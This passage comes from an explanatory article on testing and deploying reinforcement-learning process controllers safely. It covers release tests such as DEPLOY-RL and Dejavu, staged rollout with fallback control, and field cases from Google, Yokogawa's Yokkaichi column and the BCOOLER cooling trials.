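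Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on a simulator of a papermaking process and on the Tennessee Eastman process. On average, 4.4% of the controllers it released were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, which used an ensemble of neural networks. DEPLOY-RL gave a definite verdict on 88.6% of controllers and the alternative on 79.8%. Definite verdicts include rejections, so these percentages don't show how many controllers were released. When the researchers adjusted every method to give definite verdicts on 85% of controllers, the gap narrowed, with unsafe rates of 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL and 7.2% for Straddle. On Tennessee Eastman alone, 5.1% of the controllers that DEPLOY-RL released were unsafe.

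The option to abstain did more to reduce unsafe releases than any other part of the method. Without it, their share rose to 16.4%. Abstaining still carries some risk, because robust MPC, the type of controller used as the fallback, had a rate of 11.2% in the same comparison.

### What the DEPLOY-RL guarantee covers

The 4.4% is an experimental result. The mathematical guarantee concerns a different quantity:

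probability that a controller is both released and unsafe ≤ 10%

Suppose the method assesses 100 controllers and releases 20, of which 10 are unsafe. Ten of the 100 are both released and unsafe, so the guarantee holds, even though half of the released controllers are unsafe. The plant's owner wants to know the failure rate among the 20, which the guarantee doesn't usefully limit. If only 8% of candidates are unsafe to begin with, even a method that released every candidate would satisfy the guarantee.

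A controller can also fail often and still count as "safe" here. A Tennessee Eastman run lasts 960 three-minute steps, or two days, so a controller that failed in 5% of runs would meet the definition and fail about nine times a year.

The guarantee also requires the new controller to come from the same process as the 500 used for calibration. Jang and colleagues produced theirs by varying the training settings and random seeds. Engineers normally train many controllers and pick the one that looks best, which breaks this assumption, as the paper acknowledges. To preserve the guarantee, they would have to include the same selection step when producing the calibration controllers. Calibration also takes far more simulation than the search. Labelling 500 controllers at 500 runs each takes 250,000 runs. That is feasible with a fast simulator, but could take a very long time with a slow physical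 model of a refinery unit.

The contract matters most. When actual conditions differed from it by 10%, unsafe releases rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Repeated recalibration reduced that last figure to 9.2%. All these figures come from simulators. Jang and colleagues say that the guarantee is relative to the simulator and that DEPLOY-RL doesn't close the gap between simulation and reality.

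### Judging a new policy from the old one's records

Records from the real plant don't have the simulator's errors, but a different controller produced them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes the usual remedy, off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by one policy to estimate how well another would perform.

The basic tool is importance weighting. For a single decision, the new policy's expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that it takes the action times the action's cost. Multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probability gives:

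expected new cost = sum of [old probability × (new probability ÷ old probability) × cost]

This is now an average over actions that the old policy takes, so engineers can estimate it from the records. They multiply each recorded cost by the importance weight, the ratio in the inner brackets.

Suppose the column's existing controller chooses 10 tonnes of steam an hour 80% of the time and 12 tonnes 20% of the time, while the new policy would choose them 40% and 60% of the time. The weights are 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 for records at 10 tonnes and 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 for records at 12. If the cost is 1 at 10 tonnes and 2 at 12, then 100 records contain 80 costs of 1 and 20 costs of 2. Their weighted average is (80 × 0.5 × 1 + 20 × 3 × 2) ÷ 100 = 1.6, which is exactly what the new policy would cost on average.

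The weight for a sequence of decisions is the product of the ratios at every step. The probability of a sequence also depends on how the plant responds, but the response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the method needs no model of the plant.

However, the product can become extremely large or small over many decisions. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, the weight after a day of 288 five-minute decisions is 1.05²⁸⁸, or about 1.3 million. If it is 5% less likely at each step, the weight is about 0.0000004. Weights average 1 over the old policy's data, so a day with a weight of 1.3 million can't occur more often than about once in 1.3 million days, or 3,500 years. A few years of records will almost certainly contain no such day, so the estimate will leave out what would have happened on one.

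Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how quickly this happens. In a simulated task with only 20 steps, the largest possible weighted reward was about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 recorded runs was 316, and the average was 0.191. Because a standard statistical formula allows for the full possible range, it gave a lower bound of −5.8 million for a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1. Thomas and colleagues raised the bound to 0.154 by capping the extreme values. Longer tasks can need far more data. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) puts the number of runs needed for a tight bound of this kind as high as ten million, which would take about 27,000 years at one run a day.

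Capping is safe for a lower bound on reward, because it can only make the new policy look worse. But for an upper bound on cost, capping removes some of the cost and makes the new policy look safer than it is.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns the same three researchers' bound into a release rule. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. This separation prevents the problem of the 20 retrained controllers, where a search tries so many policies that one passes by luck. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no new policy.

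Repeating the whole procedure raises the risk of approving a bad policy at least once. If the chance is 5% in each round, the upper limit on the overall risk is 5% times the number of rounds, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so provides no assurance. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the original paper's claim that the limit was 10% for any number of rounds.

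### How Dejavu tests a candidate

Dejavu, the release test by Tangri and Calliess, maintains one guarantee over an unlimited series of updates. Its proposer trains a candidate controller in a simulator, with a penalty for differing from the incumbent controller, and then freezes it. While the incumbent keeps running the plant, the software uses importance weights to estimate the candidate's cost. It multiplies each cost by the importance ratios only up to the moment that cost occurs, since later decisions can't have affected it, and caps the product at about 2.7.

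The test itself works like a series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Put the costs on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m be the limit and Y the weighted cost of one recorded run. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and after each run the software multiplies it by:

1 + λ(m − Y)

Here λ is the size of the bet. If the candidate's true cost were at or above the limit, the bets would be fair at best, and the capital would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So if the capital reaches 20, the candidate passes at 95% confidence. With a limit of 0.5 and a λ of 1, a candidate whose weighted cost was always 0.2 would pass after 12 runs, while one whose cost was always 0.45 would need 62. Because the guarantee holds after any number of runs, engineers can check the result after each batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

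To cover repeated updates, Dejavu divides a fixed allowance for error. Half goes to tests against the first incumbent, a sixth to tests against its replacement, a twelfth to the next, and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the full allowance. When a candidate passes, the allowance its test used carries over to later tests. In the experiments, the chance of ever releasing an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including 2.5% for the possibility that the first incumbent was unsafe.

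Tangri and Calliess tested the method on two simulated robots, one that runs and one that steers around hazards, and on a small grid that represents a frozen lake. None of these is an industrial process, and the "production" environments were also simulations, which the researchers deliberately made harder than the training ones. Over 20 repetitions of each task, Dejavu stayed within its guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. An algorithm that learned directly in production earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit.

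Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million production steps on the running robot, 8.65 million on the hazard task and 0.80 million on the lake. At five minutes a step, those would take 91, 82 and 7.6 years. The totals cover dozens of possible updates, but a single test on either robot task could use up to 1,024 runs of 1,000 steps, or almost ten years. The incumbent controls the plant throughout, so the wait adds no risk from the candidate, but it delays any savings the candidate would have made.

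### Why the incumbent has to vary its actions

Importance weighting only works if the existing controller sometimes takes the actions the candidate would take, and does so with known probabilities. Records from a PID loop or another fixed rule don't meet this condition, so engineers would have to add small random changes to the setpoints and log the probability of each change.

Suppose they vary the column's steam around its usual setting with a standard deviation of 0.2 tonnes an hour, and the candidate varies it by the same amount around a setting 0.1 tonnes an hour higher. After a day of 144 decisions, a typical weight would be about one 66-millionth, so the records would be almost useless for judging the candidate. If the candidate's setting were only 0.01 tonnes an hour higher, the typical weight would be 0.84 and the records would be useful. This is why there is a penalty for departing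 from the incumbent. Dejavu is much better suited to a long series of small updates than to replacing a PID loop with an entirely new controller.

The guarantee also assumes that the weights never reach the cap. The average weight should then be exactly 1, but in the experiments it was 0.80 on the running robot, 0.92 on the hazard task and 0.98 on the lake. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step, the robot's cost could be up to 20 points higher than the estimate, against a limit of 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, since the released policies stayed within the guarantee in separate checks. But those checks required running the policies, which a plant can't do before release.

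Finally, the proof holds only if the runs are independent, the starting conditions come from a fixed distribution and the plant doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess note that many production systems run continuously without resets and change over time. Ten years of records would include several overhauls of the column.

### What each method has to trust

DEPLOY-RL relies on the simulator and on the engineers' list of operating conditions. Dejavu relies on the incumbent being safe, its random variations, and the plant staying the same. A poor simulator can lead DEPLOY-RL to release a dangerous controller, but in Dejavu it mostly produces candidates that fail the test.

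DEPLOY-RL could miss the deep steam cut because of a gap in the simulator, and Dejavu could miss it because the incumbent never makes such a cut. Importance weighting would then leave the cut's consequences out of the estimate, making the new controller look safer than it is.

Limiting the controller to a narrow range of actions reduces what the simulator has to get right. It also lets engineers collect relevant records by varying the incumbent's setting over most of that range. For a first release, a search like DEPLOY-RL's is the more practical of the two methods, because it can assess a controller that behaves nothing like the incumbent. A pass justifies a closely supervised trial within the permitted range, but not full control. Before the trial, engineers can run the controller in shadow mode, which shows what it would do with live readings but not how the plant would respond.

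## Putting the controller into service in stages

A staged introduction gives a new controller more influence over the plant only as evidence builds that it can use that influence safely. The usual order is a test rig, shadow mode, advisory mode, closed-loop control in a narrow range with an operator present, a wider range, and routine operation.

CISA and its partner agencies recommend the same general approach in their December 2025 guidance. Owners should first test an AI system on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from production, and only then on the production system. They should also limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety standard. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the safety laws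 that apply to many plants, and owners choose the numerical limits themselves.

### Test rigs and hardware in the loop

CISA suggests starting with simple, low-fidelity tests because engineers can repeat them quickly. For the distillation column, that might mean running the policy and the simulator on one laptop. In a more realistic hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the same type of control computer the plant uses, running its real software, to a simulated column. The computer sends a valve command, and the simulator calculates the new level and returns it as a signal, as the gauge would.

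These tests mostly find faults in the connections around the policy. Suppose the policy outputs a steam setpoint in tonnes an hour, but the control system reads it in kilograms an hour. A setpoint of 10 tonnes becomes 10 kilograms, and the steam almost stops. Training wouldn't expose this mistake, because the policy and the simulator used the same units. Engineers can also unplug the network cable, freeze the level reading or crash the controller's computer, and check each time that the fallback controller takes over smoothly. It should start from the current steam flow, not from a value it calculated days ago.

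Tests at this stage cannot harm the plant, but a rig with real pumps and hot water can still injure people nearby. The controller moves to the next stage once the fallback controller takes over in every fault on the engineers' list. Engineers repeat the tests after any later change to the software or network, even if the policy is the same.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the controller reads live data and calculates actions, while software logs them without showing or applying them. Engineers learn whether the controller can handle noisy readings, stuck gauges and feed changes that the simulator lacked. They also see where its actions differ from the existing controller's. If the two nearly match on steam flow in 98% of decisions, the remaining 2% deserve most of the attention. At 144 decisions a day, that is about three, few enough for an engineer and an operator to review together.

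A dangerous policy can look harmless because the plant never responds to the logged choices. Suppose the policy would cut the steam from 10 to 9.5 tonnes an hour. The steam stays at 10, so the next reading shows the effect of 10, and the policy is never tested on the result of its own cut. If a series of such cuts would flood the column in six hours, the log will show six hours of slightly low steam settings alongside normal column readings.

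The log can also make a sound policy look bad if the policy outputs changes instead of setpoints. When the product is purer than necessary, such a policy might propose cutting steam by 0.2 tonnes an hour. Because the proposal is only logged, the steam flow stays the same, and the policy proposes the same cut ten minutes later. After ten decisions, software that adds up the proposals would show a setpoint 2 tonnes an hour below the actual flow. Engineers can avoid this by starting each calculation from the actual steam flow.

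In shadow mode, the remaining danger to the plant comes mainly from the new data connection, which an attacker could use to get in. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system standing access to it, and such a design is enough for shadow mode. Before moving to the next stage, engineers should be able to explain every large difference between the AI controller's choices and the existing controller's. If they find a dangerous choice that the safety filter would have allowed, both the policy and the filter need more work in the simulator.

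### Advisory mode

In advisory mode, operators see the controller's recommendations and decide whether to apply them. When they apply one, engineers can compare the plant's predicted response with the real one. Operators can also object to a recommendation because of problems the records leave out, such as a drain valve that sticks in cold weather.

Bad advice can still cause harm if someone applies it. An operator who checks carefully will prevent most of this harm, but the checking makes the results harder to interpret. If operators reject 10 of 200 recommendations and the other 190 work well, the operators and the controller both contributed to that record. In closed loop, the controller would apply all 200 unless a filter stopped them. Engineers therefore need to find out, for each rejection, whether the controller was wrong or the operator was too cautious.

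Operators also apply the controller's advice slowly and irregularly. They might follow one recommendation in three, or wait 20 minutes before acting. Under those conditions, a controller that overcorrects when it responds to its own last move may look steady.

Operators may also start approving advice out of habit. If the controller makes a recommendation every ten minutes, an operator sees 72 in a 12-hour shift, and after weeks of good advice may stop checking them. CISA warns that relying too much on automation reduces oversight and awareness of what the plant is doing. If operators approve everything, the plant is effectively in closed loop, but without the automatic protection that engineers would have required for closed-loop control.

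One way to measure how well operators check recommendations is to show them a wrong one occasionally, with software that stops it from reaching the column if they accept it. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when to expect them. If they catch only 12 of 20 planted errors, a real error of the same kind has about a 40% chance of being missed. Operators would have more time for each recommendation if they saw only those that differ enough from the current setting to matter.

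A tool that flags suspicious recommendations may not help much. CISA advises comparing false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose 1% of recommendations are bad, and the tool flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, it will flag 9 bad ones and about 50 good ones. About 85% of its warnings will therefore be false, and operators may soon ignore them.

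### Closed loop, first in a narrow range

Once the controller's outputs act directly on the column, engineers can see how the two behave together, including whether the controller reacts to its own moves and makes the steam swing up and down. The controller can still do whatever harm a series of permitted actions can cause, so the first permitted range should be small. An operator with no other duties should watch the column.

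A problem may still develop faster than the operator can correct it. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Suppose the column's level starts at 50% and rises by 2.5 points a minute. The alarm sounds at 70%, after eight minutes, and the trip acts at 90%, eight minutes later. If the operator needs three minutes to diagnose the problem and two to correct it, and the column takes four minutes to respond, the correction takes effect a minute after the trip.

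An automatic handover at 62% would come more than three minutes before the alarm. If the fallback controller acts at once and the column again takes four minutes to respond, the level peaks at 72%, which sounds the alarm but doesn't trip the column. Problems that develop quickly need an automatic response, but the operator is still useful for problems that develop slowly or that nobody programmed a threshold for.

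Once the controller has done well in the narrow range, engineers can widen one limit at a time. If performance gets worse, they'll know which change to reverse. They also need to retest the fallback controller from the edges of the wider range.

A quiet season can make a controller look better than it is. Suppose sudden rainstorms cool the column sharply at random times, four times a year on average. A 35-day trial has a 68% chance of including no storms, compared with about 2% for a year-long trial. If the storms come only in summer, a winter trial won't include any. A good exit test therefore lists the conditions the controller must have met, as well as the number of days it must have run.

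### Example thresholds for the column

The figures in this table are illustrative. A real plant would set its own based on its hazard study and how quickly its equipment responds.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Evidence needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test rig | Run a simulated column through the real type of control computer | After each of 40 faults, the fallback controller takes over within 10 seconds and steam jumps by less than 0.1 tonnes an hour | Any failed handover: repair it and repeat all 40 |
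| Shadow | Log its choices | 8 weeks, or about 8,000 decisions; the filter would have corrected fewer than 1%; engineers can explain every difference above 0.5 tonnes an hour | A dangerous choice that the filter would have allowed: back to the simulator |
| Advisory | Recommend setpoints | 8 weeks; level within 3 points of the prediction after 95% of accepted moves; operators catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors | Three unexplained rejections in a week: back to shadow mode |
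| Narrow closed loop | Steam from 9.7 to 10.3 tonnes an hour; level setpoint from 48 to 52%; day shifts only | 30 shifts and 10 feed changes with no handover that the controller caused | Level outside 38–62%: immediate handover. Two handovers in a week: back to advisory mode |
| Wider closed loop | Steam from 9 to 11 tonnes an hour; level setpoint from 45 to 55%; day and night | 12 months, including the hottest and coldest weeks and 20 feed changes; at least 2% less steam than the fallback controller | Same as the narrow range. Any trip: fallback control until engineers find the cause |
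| Routine | Same range as before | Monthly review | No steam saving for two months, or two level gauges more than 3 points apart: fallback control. New version of the policy: back to the test rig |

Software has to make the immediate handovers, because people may be too slow. Engineers should decide whether to move the controller back a stage, and they need time to find out what went wrong.

The table includes steam savings as well as safety because a controller that saves nothing still adds ways for the plant to fail. To measure the savings, engineers need to compare the controller with the fallback controller in similar weather and with a similar feed, perhaps by running them on alternating days, as some trials in buildings have done. Even a year without incidents is only modest evidence about rare failures, for the statistical reasons that apply to any release test.

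This programme would take about a year and a half. A Yokogawa consultant interviewed in *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025) says a whole project, including the modelling, usually takes one to two years. Some customers have tried to go faster.

### Google's data centres, 2016–2018

Google's cooling system began by making recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check whether a recommendation would break the data centre's limits.

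Google tested the system on a live data centre by switching the recommendations on and off. It reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in the PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. At a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in the overhead would give 1.17. Switching a system on and off at one site is better evidence than comparing two years, but the published graph shows only one "typical" day.

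Operators learned some new practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But they told Google that applying it took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the direct control that followed in several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud receives a snapshot of the cooling system, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the combination that would use the least energy while meeting the safety constraints.

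Google lists eight safeguards. The software discards low-confidence actions. It checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. The other safeguards are continuous monitoring for violations, constant communication between the cloud and the site, automatic failover to a neutral state, a smooth transfer during failover, ordinary control rules as a backup, and a human override that is always available.

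The local check is especially useful because a fault in the cloud can't change the limits at the site. But the design needs a route for commands from the cloud into the control network, and in later guidance CISA prefers to avoid standing access of that kind. An owner who copied the design today would have to justify and secure that route.

Google kept the direct controller in a narrower operating range at first, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it later. Over nine months, the reduction in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with before AI control, grew from 12% to about 30%. The 40% figure from 2016 measures something else and comes from a different test, so comparing the two doesn't show that direct control worked less well than advice.

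Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to more training data, which rose from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The published figure is a twelve-month trailing average, so changes in the weather could also have affected it. If the models changed as the data grew, the controller running in July 2018 was no longer the one Google had launched. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the safeguards intervened. Engineers at another plant would need to know that to judge how much the results depended on the safeguards.

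### The Yokkaichi distillation column

Yokogawa's project at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through nearly all the stages. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022, when that business became ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. PID loops and advanced process control had failed to manage two of its valves, partly because rain and changes in air temperature disturbed the process. So operators adjusted the valves by hand, every 10 to 15 minutes according to the consultant Purdum interviewed.

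The controller uses FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), an RL algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 from an earlier method for training robots. Before the project, Yokogawa had tried it on a rig with three connected water tanks and in a simulator of an entire chemical plant. Yokogawa's *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026) reports that training for the column took 30 to 40 learning cycles. One cycle may contain many decisions, so this number isn't comparable with the step counts for SAC and PPO.

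Yokogawa (2022) describes work that began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it. They then checked the policy against past records, including how it responded to problems that had occurred. Next they ran it on live data to check whether it was stable, whether the product would meet its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

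Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine* describes an advisory step, in which operators entered the policy's valve settings themselves. Before the policy took direct control, engineers connected it to the control system, kept the existing interlocks and planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy moved the two valves itself for 840 hours. At the old rate, operators would have made about 3,400 to 5,000 adjustments in that time. The companies say the product met its specification and the column needed monitoring but essentially no intervention. But operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

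The first 35 days of the trial were in winter, so they couldn't show how the controller would handle summer. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued until the companies announced formal adoption on 30 March 2023. By then it had run for almost a year, with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) says that no problems occurred and that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant would be smaller.

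The companies' accounts differ on how much the control model changed. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. According to the case study, a new version with "even higher stability" started in April 2022. Both could be true if the old version still worked but the companies chose to improve it. But if they replaced it, they tested one version for the 35 days and another over the following year. Yokogawa also modified the model using information about its behaviour on the column, which comes close to a slow form of live training.

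The controller remains in routine use. In Yokogawa's case study, plant staff say it keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like to reach about 2%. They were developing a new model and planned to return to the current one if the new one didn't work. In December 2025, the consultant told Purdum that the controller had run for close to three years and that the customer was considering other parts of the site.

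Yokogawa has since used the algorithm on a larger scale at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. It reported using 10 to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less power, but called these initial results while a detailed evaluation continued (Yokogawa, 2025). Yokogawa's Japanese-language announcement *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) introduces an AI estimation function alongside RL control in the CENTUM system. According to Le Fil IA, the function estimates product quality from other readings and shows how much each reading contributed, which could help operators question a result.

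All the performance figures for Yokkaichi come from the companies that supplied or used the controller. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* also relies on their account of the 35-day test. Several years of use are better evidence than the press releases, because a plant manager would probably have switched off a controller that kept spoiling butadiene. But continued use doesn't confirm the 40% figure or show how the controller would behave in new conditions.

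### Keeping operators able to take over

Staff at Yokkaichi say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation. Before the AI, an operator adjusted those two valves by hand roughly 48 to 72 times in a 12-hour shift, so the fallback may depend on skills that operators no longer use every day. The operators who once phoned to ask about stopping the AI are now comfortable with it, and one member of staff put its reliability at 100%. That confidence may be deserved, but it could also make people slower to notice a failure.

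CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI has missed. It recommends training operators to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, and to know what to do when its output is wrong. However, Yokogawa reports less stress and fewer opportunities for human error at Yokkaichi, and staff there say they have learned new ways to run the column by watching the AI.

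Crews can practise regularly without giving up much of the steam saving. If a plant has five crews and each runs the column by hand for four hours a month, the controller is off for 20 hours out of about 730, or less than 3% of the time. A controller that saves 40% of the steam when it is running would then save about 39% on average.

Operators should practise dangerous handovers on a training simulator. Engineers can start the simulated column in an awkward state, switch off the AI without warning and time how long the operator takes to bring the column back under control. If a crew's average recovery time rises from 8 minutes to 14 over a year, and the hazard study allows only 12 before a trip, that crew needs more practice before it supervises the controller again.

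## Letting the controller go on learning while the plant runs

Plants keep changing after a controller's training ends, so engineers have to update the policy. They can periodically retrain it away from the plant or let it keep learning from its own actions while the plant runs. Live training needs a strong justification because the controller is again exploring on real equipment.

### Why live training can be the better choice

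Some plants have no simulator, and building one may not be worth the money. Luo and colleagues say the effort can be hard to justify for an older building unless its cooling equipment is due for a major upgrade.

Past records aren't always enough to train a controller. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hotel cooling valves whose first version trained in a model built from the building's log. For some units, the model learned that open valves go with hot rooms but not that opening a valve cools the room. The team abandoned the model and redesigned the controller to learn each night from the recorded effects of real commands.

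A controller trained in simulation can perform somewhat worse than one trained on the real equipment, even when the model is precise. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares two versions of a controller that adjusts the gains of a conventional force controller. The version trained on the real actuator followed the target force more closely than the simulation-trained version on all but one test signal, where they were about equal. Unlike a refinery unit, though, a single actuator can repeat a movement many times an hour.

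The remaining argument for continued learning is that plants change. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, studied a membrane-filtration pilot at the water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, which has no simulator. They trained software to predict the pressure at the membrane from six months of records, then let it go on learning at various speeds while they replayed later data. The slowest-learning versions, which were nearly frozen, did well on data from April 2023 but had fallen behind by July. The software only made predictions and did not control the plant.

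Changing conditions don't always require live training, however. The simulator-trained controller at Yokkaichi has run for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global. A policy can handle changes in weather or feedstock without further learning if its training covered them. The case for live training is stronger when the plant changes in ways the training didn't cover.

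### Two cooling plants with no simulator

The best-documented case of live training on large commercial equipment is a 2021 trial by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane. They ran a learning controller called BCOOLER on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, machines called chillers cool water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

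The engineers had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records from each site's existing controller, which followed fixed rules. BCOOLER read 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. It had to stay within 59 limits on the settings and 24 on measured quantities, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the buildings.

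The design builds on Google's earlier data-centre controllers. Each day, the software retrained ten neural networks on the data collected so far. For every past decision, the networks learned to predict the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 quantities subject to limits would reach. Each network started from different random values and received the data in a different order, so their predictions tended to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. The software used the standard deviation of these predictions to measure uncertainty.

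At each decision, BCOOLER worked through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits on settings.
2. It predicted the results of each combination, and discarded any whose predicted value plus one standard deviation would break a limit on a measured quantity.
3. In 95% of decisions, it chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation, which favours settings that the networks are sure about.
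4. In the other 5%, it chose at random, with a preference for combinations whose predicted energy use minus one standard deviation was low. These might turn out to be very good, and trying them would be informative.

Here is an invented example with three candidates and a limit of 45 °F on the supply water:

| Candidate | Warmest supply water (°F) | Power (kW) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 500 ± 10 | The usual choice, at 510 against B's 535 |
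| B | 44.1 ± 0.6 | 495 ± 40 | The likelier choice when exploring, at 455 against A's 490 |
| C | 44.6 ± 0.6 | 480 ± 20 | Discarded, because 44.6 + 0.6 is above 45 |

Exploratory choices had to pass the same checks as ordinary ones, so BCOOLER explored only among actions that it predicted to be acceptable. It explored in 5% of its 288 decisions per day of control, or about 14 times. The checks could still miss a bad action if all ten networks had learned from the same narrow records, because the networks could then agree on a wrong prediction and show little uncertainty.

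The existing building management system checked each of BCOOLER's actions and could change it before it reached the equipment. An operator had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could take control. Control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or produced no action, and either company could switch BCOOLER off by hand.

The engineers also left the slowest decisions out of the learning. A chiller could not start and stop more than once every two hours, so choosing how many to run meant predicting demand two hours ahead. The engineers wrote rules for that choice. They also did not let BCOOLER choose the order in which the chillers started, because that order had effects that lasted for weeks.

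### What three months of alternate days showed

BCOOLER and the old rules ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after every handover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at the campus and 13% less at the commercial complex. It broke the limits on measured quantities about as often as those rules did. Trane had tuned the rules before the trial, so the saving over a typical plant's rules might be larger.

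This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of one year with the next, but it has gaps. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved least in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment has little spare capacity. The savings grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of live training from those of software fixes and cooler autumn weather. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

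### The model that ignored its own actions

Early versions of the networks predicted energy use accurately but made almost no use of the settings. The old controller's rules were deterministic, and many settings had barely changed in the records. Weather and demand explained most of the variation in energy use, so a network could predict it with little error from those alone.

Such a network is useless for control, because it predicts nearly the same energy use for all 100,000 candidates. Its safety check would fail too. If the predicted water temperature doesn't depend on the settings, the check will approve every candidate or reject them all.

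The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model's input and comparing the change in its prediction with what they expected. For example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one when cooling demand is low, and less when demand is high. They worked out a few dozen relationships like this from expert knowledge and the records, and turned them into automatic unit tests. They then decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average error on these tests, instead of its ordinary prediction error.

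To get the model to pass, the engineers cut its inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and used different inputs for different groups of predictions. They accepted that some versions became less accurate on ordinary data because those versions were better at predicting the effects of actions.

Even then, the networks couldn't learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. One solution was to train only on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. This is the trial's best argument for live training, since the missing information came from trying things on the plant. But the trial was too short to test each change separately, so the argument isn't conclusive. A few days of approved test moves might have supplied the same information.

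### The limits that left nothing to choose

Sometimes BCOOLER discarded every candidate. The facility managers could recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write all their limits down as inequalities, and some of the limits conflicted. When no candidates were left, control returned to the old rules while engineers worked out which limits were causing the problem.

The engineers found other mistakes by comparing BCOOLER's choices with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Trane and the engineers then relaxed the limits. Relaxing a limit in an office or a shop mostly risks discomfort, but on a distillation column, each relaxed limit would need to go back to the hazard study, even if the old controller had often exceeded it without harm.

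### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

The data-centre experiment by Lazic and colleagues, in which random moves were more informative than a week of ordinary records, also shows how short live exploration can be. The controller started with a model that predicted no change at all and explored for three hours. At one move every 30 seconds, that gave it only 360 steps to learn from, far fewer than SAC or PPO would need. It could learn from so few because the model was linear and each sensor's reading depended only on nearby cooling units. The model also used the same parameters for all of the floor's many dozens of similar units, so every step supplied dozens of examples, whereas a refinery with one column would get one.

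After the three hours, the controller stopped exploring and used its model to plan, as MPC does. At the same temperature targets, it cost 94% as much to run as the existing PID controllers. When it controlled the temperature of the air at the servers directly, the figure was 90.7%, an estimated saving of about 9%. The PID controllers were cheaper to run when the water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues compared about a day of data from their controller with a week of data from the PID controllers, and they say that precise figures would require longer experiments.

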